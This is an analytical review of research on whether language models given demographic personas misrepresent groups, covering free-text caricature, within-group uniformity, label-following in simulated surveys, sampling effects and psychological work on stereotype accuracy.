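Wang and colleagues collected text from 3,200 participants. For each of 16 identities, they recruited 100 members of the group and 100 outsiders who wrote as if they belonged to it. The identities covered race, gender, four combinations of the two, three generations, and disability. They tested mid-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

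The researchers expected the models to sound like the outsiders because, when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears in online training text, the writer may well be someone who is not blind. A model given that label will then write in the same voice.

The researchers asked nine questions. One was about what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Two were political, chosen because a large election survey showed that opinion on them varied with identity. Three were annotation tasks, in which the writer either judged whether messages were offensive or rephrased complaints in a positive way. The remaining three tested whether identity labels widen the range of a model's ideas, and had no human answers for comparison.

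Wang and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answers and those of each human group in six ways, based on shared words and phrases, embeddings, and a five-point rating of each answer. They first removed explicit identity words so that phrases like "as a woman" could not determine the result. With four models, this gives 24 tests for each identity on a single question.

| Identity | Life with the identity: tests closer to outsiders | Political questions: tests closer to outsiders |
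|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | no majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 of 48 |

The table shows the tests in which the model was closer to the outsiders by a statistically significant margin. The White persona's result fits the researchers' explanation, since White Americans seldom write about being White, while other people do write about White identity. The result also shows that this error isn't confined to minorities.

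On the annotation tasks, the models' answers were no closer to those of outsiders than to those of insiders. Neither the label nor a real person's identity changed the answers much, so there was little for a model to misrepresent. This null result offers some reassurance to people who use models to label data, but it covers only a handful of messages and two traits, race and gender.

The counts are weaker evidence than they appear. All six measures use the same texts, so 18 out of 24 amounts to far fewer than 18 independent confirmations. A significant result shows which human group was closer but not by how much, and the insiders and outsiders often did not differ significantly from each other.

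Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets of human answers and judged that a language model had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women, but none of the answers by women themselves. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 imitations and 2 answers by non-binary people themselves. These answers stayed in the data and would make the outsiders' imitations look more like a model's answers. The effect matters most for the two measures that match each model answer to its nearest human one, because a few chatbot-written texts could provide many of the matches. For men and Millennials, the suspect answers came mostly from insiders, and neither group is among those the models clearly misportrayed. The suspect answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, especially on measures that average over all the texts, but they weaken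 the results for women and non-binary people.

### How much members of a group resemble each other

Wang and colleagues also tested for within-group flattening. For each set of 100 answers, they calculated the share of words and phrases that were rare in the other answers, two measures of how widely the embeddings were spread, and how many of the five possible ratings appeared. Nearly every model had less variety than the human insiders on nearly every measure, for all 16 identities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five ratings in 100 answers. (Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, did not restore human variety before the text became nonsense.)

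Part of this difference may come from the method. The participants rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. Ratings from 100 people with different standards would vary more than ratings from a single rater, even if the texts were equally varied. The prompt for most questions also limited the models to one paragraph of four or five sentences, and texts of similar length and form have similar embeddings.

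*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It re-examines *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' answers to open-ended prompts were very alike even without a persona. For the average model, about 70% of the similarity scores were 0.8 or higher, where 1 means identical. The original study compared these scores with those for answers to different prompts, which is an easy standard to exceed. The later paper compared them with scores for pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, largely because they shared a language, topic, length and register.

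*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) studied chatbot use by survey respondents. On a question about how drone operators should handle people's data, model-written answers had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for human answers. The model-written answers were also longer (31 words compared with 12) and typically covered four themes, while human answers typically covered one. If every model-written answer lists the same four themes, the answers will look alike even though each contains more ideas than a person's does.

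Models write uniformly even without a group label, so comparing their texts with human ones can't show how much of the uniformity comes from the label. Changing only the group while holding the model and task constant is more informative. Lee, Montgomery and Lai did this in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024), using the version of ChatGPT available in July 2023. They asked for 30-word texts about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups, in 13 formats that included biographies, funny stories and self-introductions. With 500 texts for each combination, they had 52,000 texts and about 13 million pairs to compare.

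Texts about African Americans were more similar to each other than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarity scores are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time. The difference between women and men was only 0.037 standard deviations, or about 51% by the same calculation. With 13 million pairs, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

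The racial difference appeared with all seven ways of computing the embeddings. The gender difference was less stable. With two of the seven, texts about Asian and White men were more alike than texts about women of the same race, the reverse of the overall result. ChatGPT also wrote more often about hardship when the subject belonged to a minority, but the racial difference remained both among texts about hardship and among texts about other topics.

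Lee and colleagues had no human texts, so their study cannot rule out that real people's writing shows the same differences. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues can help with that. They scored the variety of each group's texts, with the models knowing only the persona's race:

| Group | Variety in the models' texts | Variety in people's texts |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
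| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The people in each group varied about equally, but the models gave White personas much more variety than the others. The published formula is an average distance between pairs of texts, which cannot rise much above 1 in groups of this size, so the scores must be on some other scale. The ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

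The study also roughly measures between-group variation, using the difference between how spread out a group's texts are and how spread out all the texts are together. The score was 0.105 for people, 0.453 for models given only race, and 0.314 for models given a full profile. The extra facts reduced the exaggeration, but the models still separated the groups far more than people's own writing did.

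### What has changed in newer models

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced several times. Lutz and colleagues did the best repetition of the marked-words method on later models, testing five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They collected self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race and gender, and found the same themes as before. The models portrayed Black personas as resilient, Middle Eastern personas as religious, and White men as straightforward and fond of beer. Nonbinary personas wrote about gender. Their text had the most marked words and the least variety, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did badly on these measures. The models sometimes answered English prompts in another language, up to 10.5% of the time for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% for any other group.

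Larger models did not do better. The two worst performers were Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and the best was the small OLMo 2 7B. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, likewise found more stereotypes in the character profiles that larger models wrote, even when the models were prompted to avoid them.

Evidence on more recent commercial models is less direct. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word-association test instead of free text. All seven models linked Straattaal, a Dutch street slang with roots in several immigrant languages, to names that suggest a migration background. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of the strongest associations. When the prompt named the ethnic categories, the larger models came close to the maximum score. This fits the free-text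 finding that an explicit label brings out stereotypes, although associating a slang with a group is a much simpler task than writing as a member of that group.

Newer models can keep personas distinct. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier picked the correct author of a post or comment from 43 personas 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. The paper treats this as a success because it shows that the simulated users had not collapsed into a single voice. But like the individuation step in *CoMPosT*, this result can't distinguish a faithful persona from a caricature without a test for exaggeration. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the *CoMPosT* test as one of ten tasks in an open-source framework for simulated agents. The framework works with different underlying models, which should make the test easier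 to repeat on newer ones.

Lutz and colleagues also gave their models multiple-choice survey questions, and the groups ranked differently on these than in the self-descriptions. The simulated opinions were closest to the real ones for Black personas and furthest for White personas, even though the non-White personas' self-descriptions kept returning to heritage and culture. A model can therefore choose roughly the right survey answers for a group and still write a caricature when asked to speak for one of its members.

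## Experiments that change the label or the way an answer is drawn

Researchers can investigate why a simulated gap between groups is the wrong size by changing only the label in the prompt, or by keeping the prompt the same and changing how they draw an answer from the model.

### Giving a respondent someone else's profile

The most informative experiment with labels is in *Necessary for What?*, published in November 2026 by Wang, Shan and Ku (a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied free text). The experiment used two surveys of Americans. A Pew Research Center panel survey on economic inequality supplied 1,000 respondents and 63 questions, and an International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) survey on national identity supplied 1,513 respondents and 27 questions.

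For each question, the model received eight of the respondent's real answers to other questions, so it always had some individuating information, meaning facts about a particular person beyond group membership. It also received the respondent's own demographic profile, the profile of another respondent picked at random, or no profile. Each profile had 15 fields, including age, education, race or ethnicity, religion and income. The researchers recorded the probability of each possible answer instead of taking a single answer. They tested eleven open-weight models on both surveys and three company-hosted models (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5) on the Pew questions.

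They counted a group difference only if the gap in the survey was at least 5 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. The Pew data had 1,281 such gaps and the ISSP data had 1,268. A model reproduced a gap if its simulated gap passed the same test in the same direction, so a reproduced gap could still be the wrong size.

Given the eight answers and no profile, the median open-weight model reproduced 22.6% of the Pew gaps. Adding the right profile raised this to 41.8%, while adding someone else's profile cut it to 11.6%. The eight answers were the same each time, so the wrong profile overrode some of what they showed about the person.

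Wang, Shan and Ku devised a regrouping test to find out what the simulated gaps depend on. Suppose a model gives anyone labelled rich a 70% chance of owning shares and anyone labelled poor a 20% chance, whatever their other answers. When each person has the right profile, the simulated gap is 50 points, and there is no way to tell from it that the model ignored the person's other answers. The researchers then shuffle the profiles among people and group the same predictions in two ways. The gap is still 50 points when they group by the label in the prompt, but it is close to zero when they group by people's actual incomes, because each income group now contains a random mix of labels. If the model relied on people's other answers instead, the gap would be close to zero by label and would persist by actual income.

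With shuffled profiles, the median model reproduced 36% of the Pew gaps when the researchers grouped its predictions by label, and 12% when they grouped them by each person's real demographics. The ISSP figures were 25% and 12%. In one example, Americans with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 points more likely to own shares outside retirement accounts than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the gap was 51 points between people labelled with those incomes and 2 points between people who actually had them.

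This is label-following, or answering from the demographic label in the prompt more than from other information about the person. It seems to occur with unshuffled prompts too, because most of the gaps that models reproduced with the right profiles (80% for Pew and 57% for the ISSP) also appeared when the label was paired with someone else's profile.

Following a label isn't always a mistake, though. Income is good evidence about whether someone owns shares, and little in the prompt indicates that the profile is false. The researchers therefore gave the same profiles and answers to a logistic regression trained on other respondents. The regression also followed the swapped labels, but it made more use of the person's answers than the language models did. When respondents were grouped by their true labels, it reproduced 27% of the Pew gaps and 15% of the ISSP gaps, compared with 12% for the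 median language model on both. The evidence that language models underuse information about the individual is therefore fairly strong for the economic questions and weak for those about national identity.

In another comparison, which used no false profiles, seven of the models answered with the right profile but without the eight earlier answers. They reproduced 40.4% of the Pew gaps, compared with 41.8% when they had both, so the earlier answers added almost nothing to the group comparisons. Even much more information may not help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins with real people on 164 outcomes in 19 pre-registered studies. According to Wang, Shan and Ku, it found that twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins built from demographics alone.

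Deleting a label mainly affects the comparisons that the label defines. When the researchers cut five of the profile's 15 fields, including religion, the share of religious gaps that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. The share hardly changed for traits still in the profile. The regression still reproduced half of the religious gaps from the remaining traits and answers, so the prompt contained information about religious differences that the models didn't use.

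These results weaken the common practice of validating synthetic respondents by checking that they reproduce known relationships between demographics and attitudes. Argyle and colleagues included this check among their tests of algorithmic fidelity. A model can pass much of it by responding to labels, without representing the individuals they describe.

### Label-following with gaps that are too small

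Most models in this experiment understated the differences between groups. Even with the right profiles, the median model's gaps were about a fifth of the real size in both surveys, while the regression's gaps were 74% of the real size for Pew and 55% for the ISSP. The label determined which simulated people differed, but it usually changed their answers only slightly.

Models varied widely around the median. For the Pew questions, the typical simulated gap ranged from about 1% of the real one for Qwen2.5 7B to 85% for Gemma 4 31B, and was 64% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The larger model did better in all five families tested at two sizes. The best models still reproduced only about 60% of the Pew gaps, compared with 82% for the regression.

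The type of question also had a large effect. The researchers divided the Pew questions into those about people's own circumstances, such as debts, savings and money worries, and those about their attitudes to subjects such as the causes of inequality and the duties of government.

| Type of question | Real gaps tested | Reproduced by the median model | Reproduced by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
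| Circumstances | 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes | 807 | 22% | 77% |

Even among real gaps of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances but only 34% of those in attitudes. Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. They describe the split between circumstances and attitudes as exploratory, and they got the idea for it from racial differences in the same data. The split still fits Ratto's finding that models exaggerate some differences and erase others. However, Ratto found erased gaps on questions about lived experience, where Wang, Shan and Ku's explanation would predict the best results.

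Some groups whose attitudes differ in the survey hardly differ in the simulation. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven open-weight models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression put them 17 points apart.

Some models reversed other gaps between groups. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models put the atheists higher. A simple political stereotype does not easily explain this, since a model that treated atheists as left-wing would probably have got the direction right. In the ISSP data, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for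 being truly American, and six models reversed this. A stereotype is a more natural explanation here, because a model might assume that people from an immigrant group would reject ancestry as a test. The regression got the direction right, so the respondents' own data did not suggest the reversed gap.

### What a model encodes about groups and what it uses

A model might understate the differences between groups because it has learned little about them, or because its answers don't reflect what it has learned. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined the internals of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and distinguished three properties that are easy to confuse.

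Group information is readable if a researcher can recover a group's opinions from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Earlier work had shown that this is possible. The information is faithful if groups with more similar opinions also have more similar activations. It is used if it affects the model's answers.

To test faithfulness, Robbani took 169 groups defined by pairs of traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and measured the distance between each pair of groups twice, once from their answers to Pew surveys and once from the model's activations. At the best places in the model, the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63, after a correction for having searched over a thousand places. They matched well for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, and poorly for those defined by race and religion. Models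 from a second family, Qwen3, showed a similar pattern.

Replacing the entire identity in the prompt tested whether the model used it. On average, this brought the model's answer about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answer, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 points, but swapping the identity moved the model's answer by 1.7 points.

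The average probably understates how much the answers moved, because it counts only movement that ends nearer the truth. Suppose the true figures for two groups are 40% and 60%, and a model gives 30% and 90%. Both answers are 30 points from the second group's true figure, so swapping the first identity for the second scores zero, although the answer moves by 60 points. The example with the two age groups suggests that the answers moved little, but the average can't be used alone to distinguish an unresponsive model from one that exaggerates.

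Robbani also copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, one layer at a time, to see whether this moved the answer towards the first group's real opinions. After corrections for multiple tests, one clear effect remained, for groups defined by race and ideology. The model's internal arrangement of these groups was relatively poor, and no effect remained for the groups it arranged best. A faithful internal arrangement therefore did not guarantee that the model used it, at least in Mistral-7B, the only model tested this way.

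Estimates read directly from one small component of the model were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers were. But a much simpler estimate, the average of other groups' real answers to the same question, was closer still. Neither the component nor the model's answers could rank the groups very accurately on a particular question. The model captured roughly which groups are alike in general, which isn't enough to predict how they differ on an issue such as gun control. These results therefore don't show that the model contains accurate information about each group's opinions and fails to express it.

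### How taking the likeliest answer changes a gap

Both experiments used the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Many of the studies that found exaggerated gaps instead took a single answer from each simulated person, which can greatly change the gap.

The figures in the next table are hypothetical. In each row, the model's probabilities are exactly right and the real gap is 10 points. The columns show three ways of turning those probabilities into answers. The first draws answers at random in proportion to the probabilities. The second squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, as a temperature setting of 0.5 does. The third always takes the most likely answer.

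| Real support in the two groups | Drawn in proportion | Partly sharpened | Likeliest answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 55% and 45% | 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% |
| 70% and 60% | 70% and 60% | 84% and 69% | 100% and 100% |
| 95% and 85% | 95% and 85% | 99.7% and 97% | 100% and 100% |

Taking the likeliest answer turns a 10-point gap between the two groups into a 100-point gap when their majorities are on opposite sides, and erases the gap when they are on the same side. In either case, it removes all disagreement within the groups. Partial sharpening has a similar but milder effect, widening gaps near the middle of the scale and narrowing those near the ends.

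Taking one answer per person is not a problem in itself, since random draws in the right proportions preserve the gap on average. The problem arises if the model's single answers already favour the majority too strongly, and a prompt that asks for a prediction encourages this. Suppose a proportion *p* of a group would say yes, and a model predicts yes for its members with probability *q*. The chance of a correct prediction is

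*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If 55% of the group would say yes, a model that predicts yes at random 55% of the time is right 50.5% of the time, while one that always predicts yes is right 55% of the time. Scoring models on their accuracy about individuals therefore favours predicting the same answer for everyone in the group, even though this misrepresents the group.

Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt asked for such a prediction, and their results suggest that the models behaved roughly that way. When the researchers repeated the same American prompts at temperature 1, which does not sharpen the models' output distribution, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed. Real people with the same profile disagree much more, since even the study's lookup table of most common answers was wrong for about 41% of people. The repeated runs show that each model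 nearly always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but not that it was the answer most people would give.

The near-universal answers that Smith reported for Pew's digital twins also came from a design with one answer per respondent. Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that this way of drawing answers can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity, and might enlarge the small gaps they found. Drawing one answer per respondent could also help explain why Taday Morocho and colleagues found that profiles had little effect on most questions and a large effect on a few. A label changes the most likely answer only if it shifts the majority to a different answer, which is easiest on questions where opinion is nearly even.

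### Checking the arithmetic against distribution prompts

If exaggeration came only from taking the model's most likely answer, asking the model for the probability of each answer should remove it. Chen and colleagues tried asking for a single answer and asking for probabilities, using the same people and questions. Asking for probabilities greatly improved the overall totals.

The effect on η², the share of variation that group membership explains, was much less consistent. The table shows the median excess over the human figure and leaves out Llama 3.1 8B because most of its answers to the distribution prompt were unusable.

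| Model | American questions, single answer | American questions, distribution | International questions, single answer | International questions, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the excess fell on both surveys, as expected from the arithmetic. For Sonnet, it rose on the American questions and hardly changed on the international ones. Haiku's improvement on the international questions is doubtful because 40% of its distribution answers there were invalid. At face value, these figures mean that single answers explain some of the exaggeration in Llama and little of it in Sonnet.

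But η² is awkward to use with distribution prompts. Reducing each distribution to its most likely option, as the study does when it scores accuracy, reintroduces the step under test. Using each distribution's average instead removes the disagreement within the group. Suppose the model correctly gives 55% for everyone in one group and 45% for everyone in another. The averages don't vary within either group, so η² is 100% even though the gap between the groups is correct. To get the right η², the analyst has to include the spread of each distribution or draw answers from it at random. Comparing the simulated and real gaps in percentage points under both prompts would be a cleaner test.

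### Why some studies find gaps too large and others too small

Chen and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, as did Wang, Shan and Ku, but the two studies reached opposite results. In the first, every model's median gap between the highest and lowest groups was at least 1.3 times the real gap. In the second, Llama's median gap on the Pew questions was 0.27 times the real gap. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

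The studies differed in which gaps they counted as well as in how they took answers. A model that simulated a 15-point gap between every two groups on every question would make a real 30-point gap half its correct size and a real 3-point gap five times its correct size. Wang, Shan and Ku included only real gaps of at least 5 points, so they could not detect gaps that a model had invented where people barely differ. Chen and colleagues included those cases, which produced some of their most striking results. But the choice of gaps can't account for all the shrinkage in the later study, because the regression was tested on the same selection and produced gaps much closer to the real size.

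The profiles also differed, since Chen and colleagues' American profiles listed both political views and party, while the 15 fields in *Necessary for What?* included neither. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) removed parts of the profile and found that a political label is a powerful cue. They used GPT-4.1-mini and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, and measured how far the overall simulated answers were from the human ones.

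| Information in the profile | Average difference from human answers |
|---|---|
| All eight traits | 0.090 |
| Without ideology | 0.098 |
| Without ideology or party | 0.186 |
| No profile | 0.265 |

Removing ideology made little difference if party remained, but removing both doubled the error. Chapala and colleagues also tested whether each trait made simulated subgroups resemble their real counterparts more than they resembled other subgroups. Only ideology and party helped much. The other six traits, including race, age and gender, helped about a tenth as much or less.

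This doesn't prove that the model gives race too little weight. The researchers drew each trait independently, so their simulated Black and White respondents had the same mix of parties. Real Black and White Americans differ in party, so the race label alone had to produce a gap that race and party produce together in the real population. Party is also a very good predictor of real answers to political questions, and it was not the strongest cue in every experiment. When Robbani swapped identities, the answers improved most for groups defined by education and income, and hardly at all for groups defined by race and party.

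The strength of the label and the way an answer is drawn could together explain much of the conflict. A strong cue such as "very conservative" may move the probability of an answer from 60% to 40%, and taking the likeliest answer then produces a complete split between liberals and conservatives. A weaker cue may move it from 70% to 65%, and taking the likeliest answer then produces no difference. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and to test it researchers would need to vary the label, the prompt format and the choice of gaps one at a time, with the same model and questions. It also doesn't explain some cases, such as the 74-point gap between education levels that Chen and colleagues found on an international question, where the profile contained no political label.

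### Possible causes in training

The way researchers draw an answer from a model can enlarge or erase a gap, but it can't explain why the model's probabilities are wrong or why it writes so much about identity in free text. Several explanations attribute these problems to the model's training, but the evidence for them is less direct.

One possible explanation is that much of the text about a group is written by people outside it. Wang and colleagues proposed this to explain why models sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. The reversed gap between respondents of Mexican and English origin is also consistent with this explanation, because the models' error must have come from somewhere other than the survey data. But both findings come from models that had already been trained. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text with different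 proportions written by group members and outsiders, and none of the experiments described here did that.

Initial training rewards a language model for matching the variety in text, not for always choosing the most common continuation. The model learns to predict the next word, and its penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If 60% of texts continue one way and 40% another, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives those continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%. It is therefore misleading to explain caricatures simply by saying that training rewards likely text.

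Variety in text can differ from variety among people. A blind person writing about border policy may never mention being blind, and a text that does mention it is more likely to be about blindness. A model that matched such texts perfectly could therefore still write a caricature when a prompt begins with the label. This would explain the free-text results, but it remains a conjecture.

Researchers often blame the later training in which developers adjust a model to be helpful and inoffensive. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave three models the profiles of 100 World Values Survey respondents. On half of the 16 questions, the models generated the same point of view whatever the demographic traits.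 For example, they always argued in favour of video surveillance in public places. Yu and colleagues attribute this to human feedback, but did not test a model without such training.

Chapala and colleagues also suspect that later training pushes models towards socially approved answers. On average, all three models they tested chose these answers more often than people did. If a model gives every group the approved answer, the gaps between groups shrink. But the approved answers were also the more left-wing ones, so a political lean could produce the same result. Llama 3.1 70B was also less likely than real respondents to favour gay marriage, which doesn't fit a general push towards approval. All three models had been through later training, so this study can't show what that training changed either.

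Robbani comes closest to a test, because the main experiments used a version of Mistral-7B without this later training. That version's answers barely changed when the identity changed. Swapping the identity reduced total error by 3.9% in an instruction-tuned version, compared with less than 2% in the original. Later training therefore can't be the only cause of small gaps between groups, at least in this model family. It could still make answers more uniform within each group, which the identity swap did not measure.

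## What is known about human stereotypes

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their caricatures may just repeat human stereotypes. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of people's beliefs about groups for decades, and their methods help show which errors people and models share.

### Measuring whether a belief about a group is accurate

Researchers test a stereotype's accuracy by asking people to estimate something that can be checked, such as the percentage of Asian Americans who complete college, and comparing the answers with a reliable figure, such as one from the census. Judd and Park (1993) set out how to define and assess this kind of accuracy in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*. For simulated groups, it helps to ask separately whether a belief is right about each group's average, the difference between groups, and the spread within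 each group.

A belief can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the hypothetical example below, someone estimates the share of people in each of four groups who have a college degree.

| Group | True share | Believed share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 15% |
| B | 40% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 75% |

This person ranks the groups correctly, and the correlation between the two columns is 1, the highest possible value. The average across the four groups, 45%, is also right. But every gap between groups is twice its real size. A correlation measures whether beliefs rise and fall with the facts, but not by how much. To detect exaggeration, researchers have to look at the discrepancies, the differences in percentage points between belief and fact.

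### The dispute over accuracy

*Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015) argues that stereotype accuracy is one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. It collects correlations between beliefs and facts from more than 50 studies. The table shows how many of these correlations were above 0.5, a level that only about 5% of effects in social psychology reach.

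| Beliefs about | Average belief of a sample | Beliefs of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no figure |

The two columns differ so much because averaging many people's answers cancels out individual errors. Averaging also makes the comparison with other effects in social psychology less impressive, since many of those effects concern individuals.

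Jussim and colleagues also compared people's beliefs with the real differences between groups. In 34 studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes, the most common result was that a sample's average belief was close to the truth. When it was wrong, it understated the real difference more often than it overstated it. Americans' political stereotypes, by contrast, usually get the direction of the differences between Democrats and Republicans right but exaggerate their size, typically by half a standard deviation or more.

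Their standards are fairly generous. They count a correlation of at least 0.4 as accurate, and also a belief within 10 percentage points of the truth. A belief 10 to 20 points off counts as partly accurate. By these standards, none of the four estimates in the example above is inaccurate, although together they double every gap.

Some of the dispute is about definitions. Psychologists used to define stereotypes as false or exaggerated beliefs, and some textbooks still do. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jussim replies that under that definition researchers would have to prove a belief false before calling it a stereotype, and that they have rarely done so. This is a good argument for leaving inaccuracy out of the definition, but it doesn't show how accurate any particular stereotype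 is.

A more serious problem is choosing the facts to compare beliefs with. Census figures are a sound standard for beliefs about college degrees. For beliefs about character, researchers often have only questionnaires, sometimes filled in by whichever students were available. Even a good measure may not measure what people have in mind. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) give the example of the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. In 2013, men averaged 531 out of 800 and women 499. Scores also reflect effort and the help students receive, so someone who is right about the gap in scores could still be wrong to take it as a gap in innate ability.

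The choice of traits also affects how accurate stereotypes appear. Researchers can only test beliefs for which a figure exists, so they tend to study traits such as income and education. No such figures exist for how many people are "resilient" or "wise", two of the words that models overuse for minority personas. Accuracy can also look easy if the list mixes traits on which two groups obviously differ a great deal with traits on which they hardly differ, because anyone who knows the obvious differences will give estimates that correlate highly with the real figures.

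Critics also object that a stereotype can be right about a group's average and still be inaccurate, because the average does not describe every member. Jussim and colleagues attribute this objection to the American Psychological Association's brief to the US Supreme Court in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a sex discrimination case. They reply that it confuses claims about groups with claims about individuals, and that one day's temperatures in Juneau and Boston can't refute the fact that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. Their reply is a correct defence of beliefs about groups, but it doesn't justify using such a belief to describe one person, which is what users ask a model to do with a persona prompt.

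### National character

Stereotypes fail most clearly in describing the personalities of nations. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious or calm. They compared these descriptions with personality tests on which 25,732 people in 30 cultures had rated themselves and 11,479 people in 47 cultures had been rated by someone who knew them well.

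The descriptions and the measured personalities were almost unrelated. Across all traits and both kinds of test, the median correlation was 0.04. Comparing whole profiles within each culture gave a median correlation of about zero, and for England the correlation with acquaintances' ratings was strongly negative (−0.57). People were describing their own culture, so belonging to a group did not make their beliefs about it accurate.

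The differences people believed in were also much too large. In raters' descriptions, German-speaking Swiss scored 28 points higher than Indonesians on conscientiousness, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. When people rated individuals they knew, the largest difference between any two cultures was 8 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers standardised the beliefs using the variation among raters' judgements, which may differ from the variation among real people.

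Noise can't explain the result, because the average of about 81 raters was very stable, with a reliability of 0.94, even though two raters from the same culture agreed only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.17. People therefore shared a clear picture of their nation that the personality tests did not support. A language model could reproduce such a picture consistently, and its consistency would not be evidence that the picture was true.

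The tests may be partly to blame. Terracciano and colleagues mention translation problems and some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement they are given. People may also compare themselves with their neighbours, so that a punctual person in a very punctual country gives herself an average score. Jussim and colleagues note that another study, which measured behaviour instead of using self-ratings, found national stereotypes quite accurate. But the tests do pick up some group differences. In many countries, women score somewhat higher on warmth and men on assertiveness, as the common stereotypes suggest.

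### Why people exaggerate real differences

Bordalo and colleagues offer a formal explanation of how a true difference between groups turns into an exaggerated belief. They build on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of representativeness, which is that people judge by what is distinctive about a category and neglect what is common in it. A trait is representative of a group if it is relatively more frequent there than in a comparison group:

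representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

In their account, people give representative traits too much weight because those traits come to mind most easily. One version of the model multiplies each trait's true share by the trait's representativeness raised to the power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Beliefs are accurate when θ is 0 and become more distorted as θ increases.

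Bordalo and colleagues use the example of the stereotype that people in Florida are old. The first three columns of figures below show the census data they used and the ratios between those figures. The last two show the results of their formula for two illustrative values of θ.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida, θ = 1 | Believed share in Florida, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
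| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

People aged 65 and over are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but they have the highest ratio. When θ is 3, they become the largest group in the believed population. The stereotype has a "kernel of truth", because Florida has a larger share of old people than the country as a whole, but it is a poor predictor of a randomly chosen Floridian's age.

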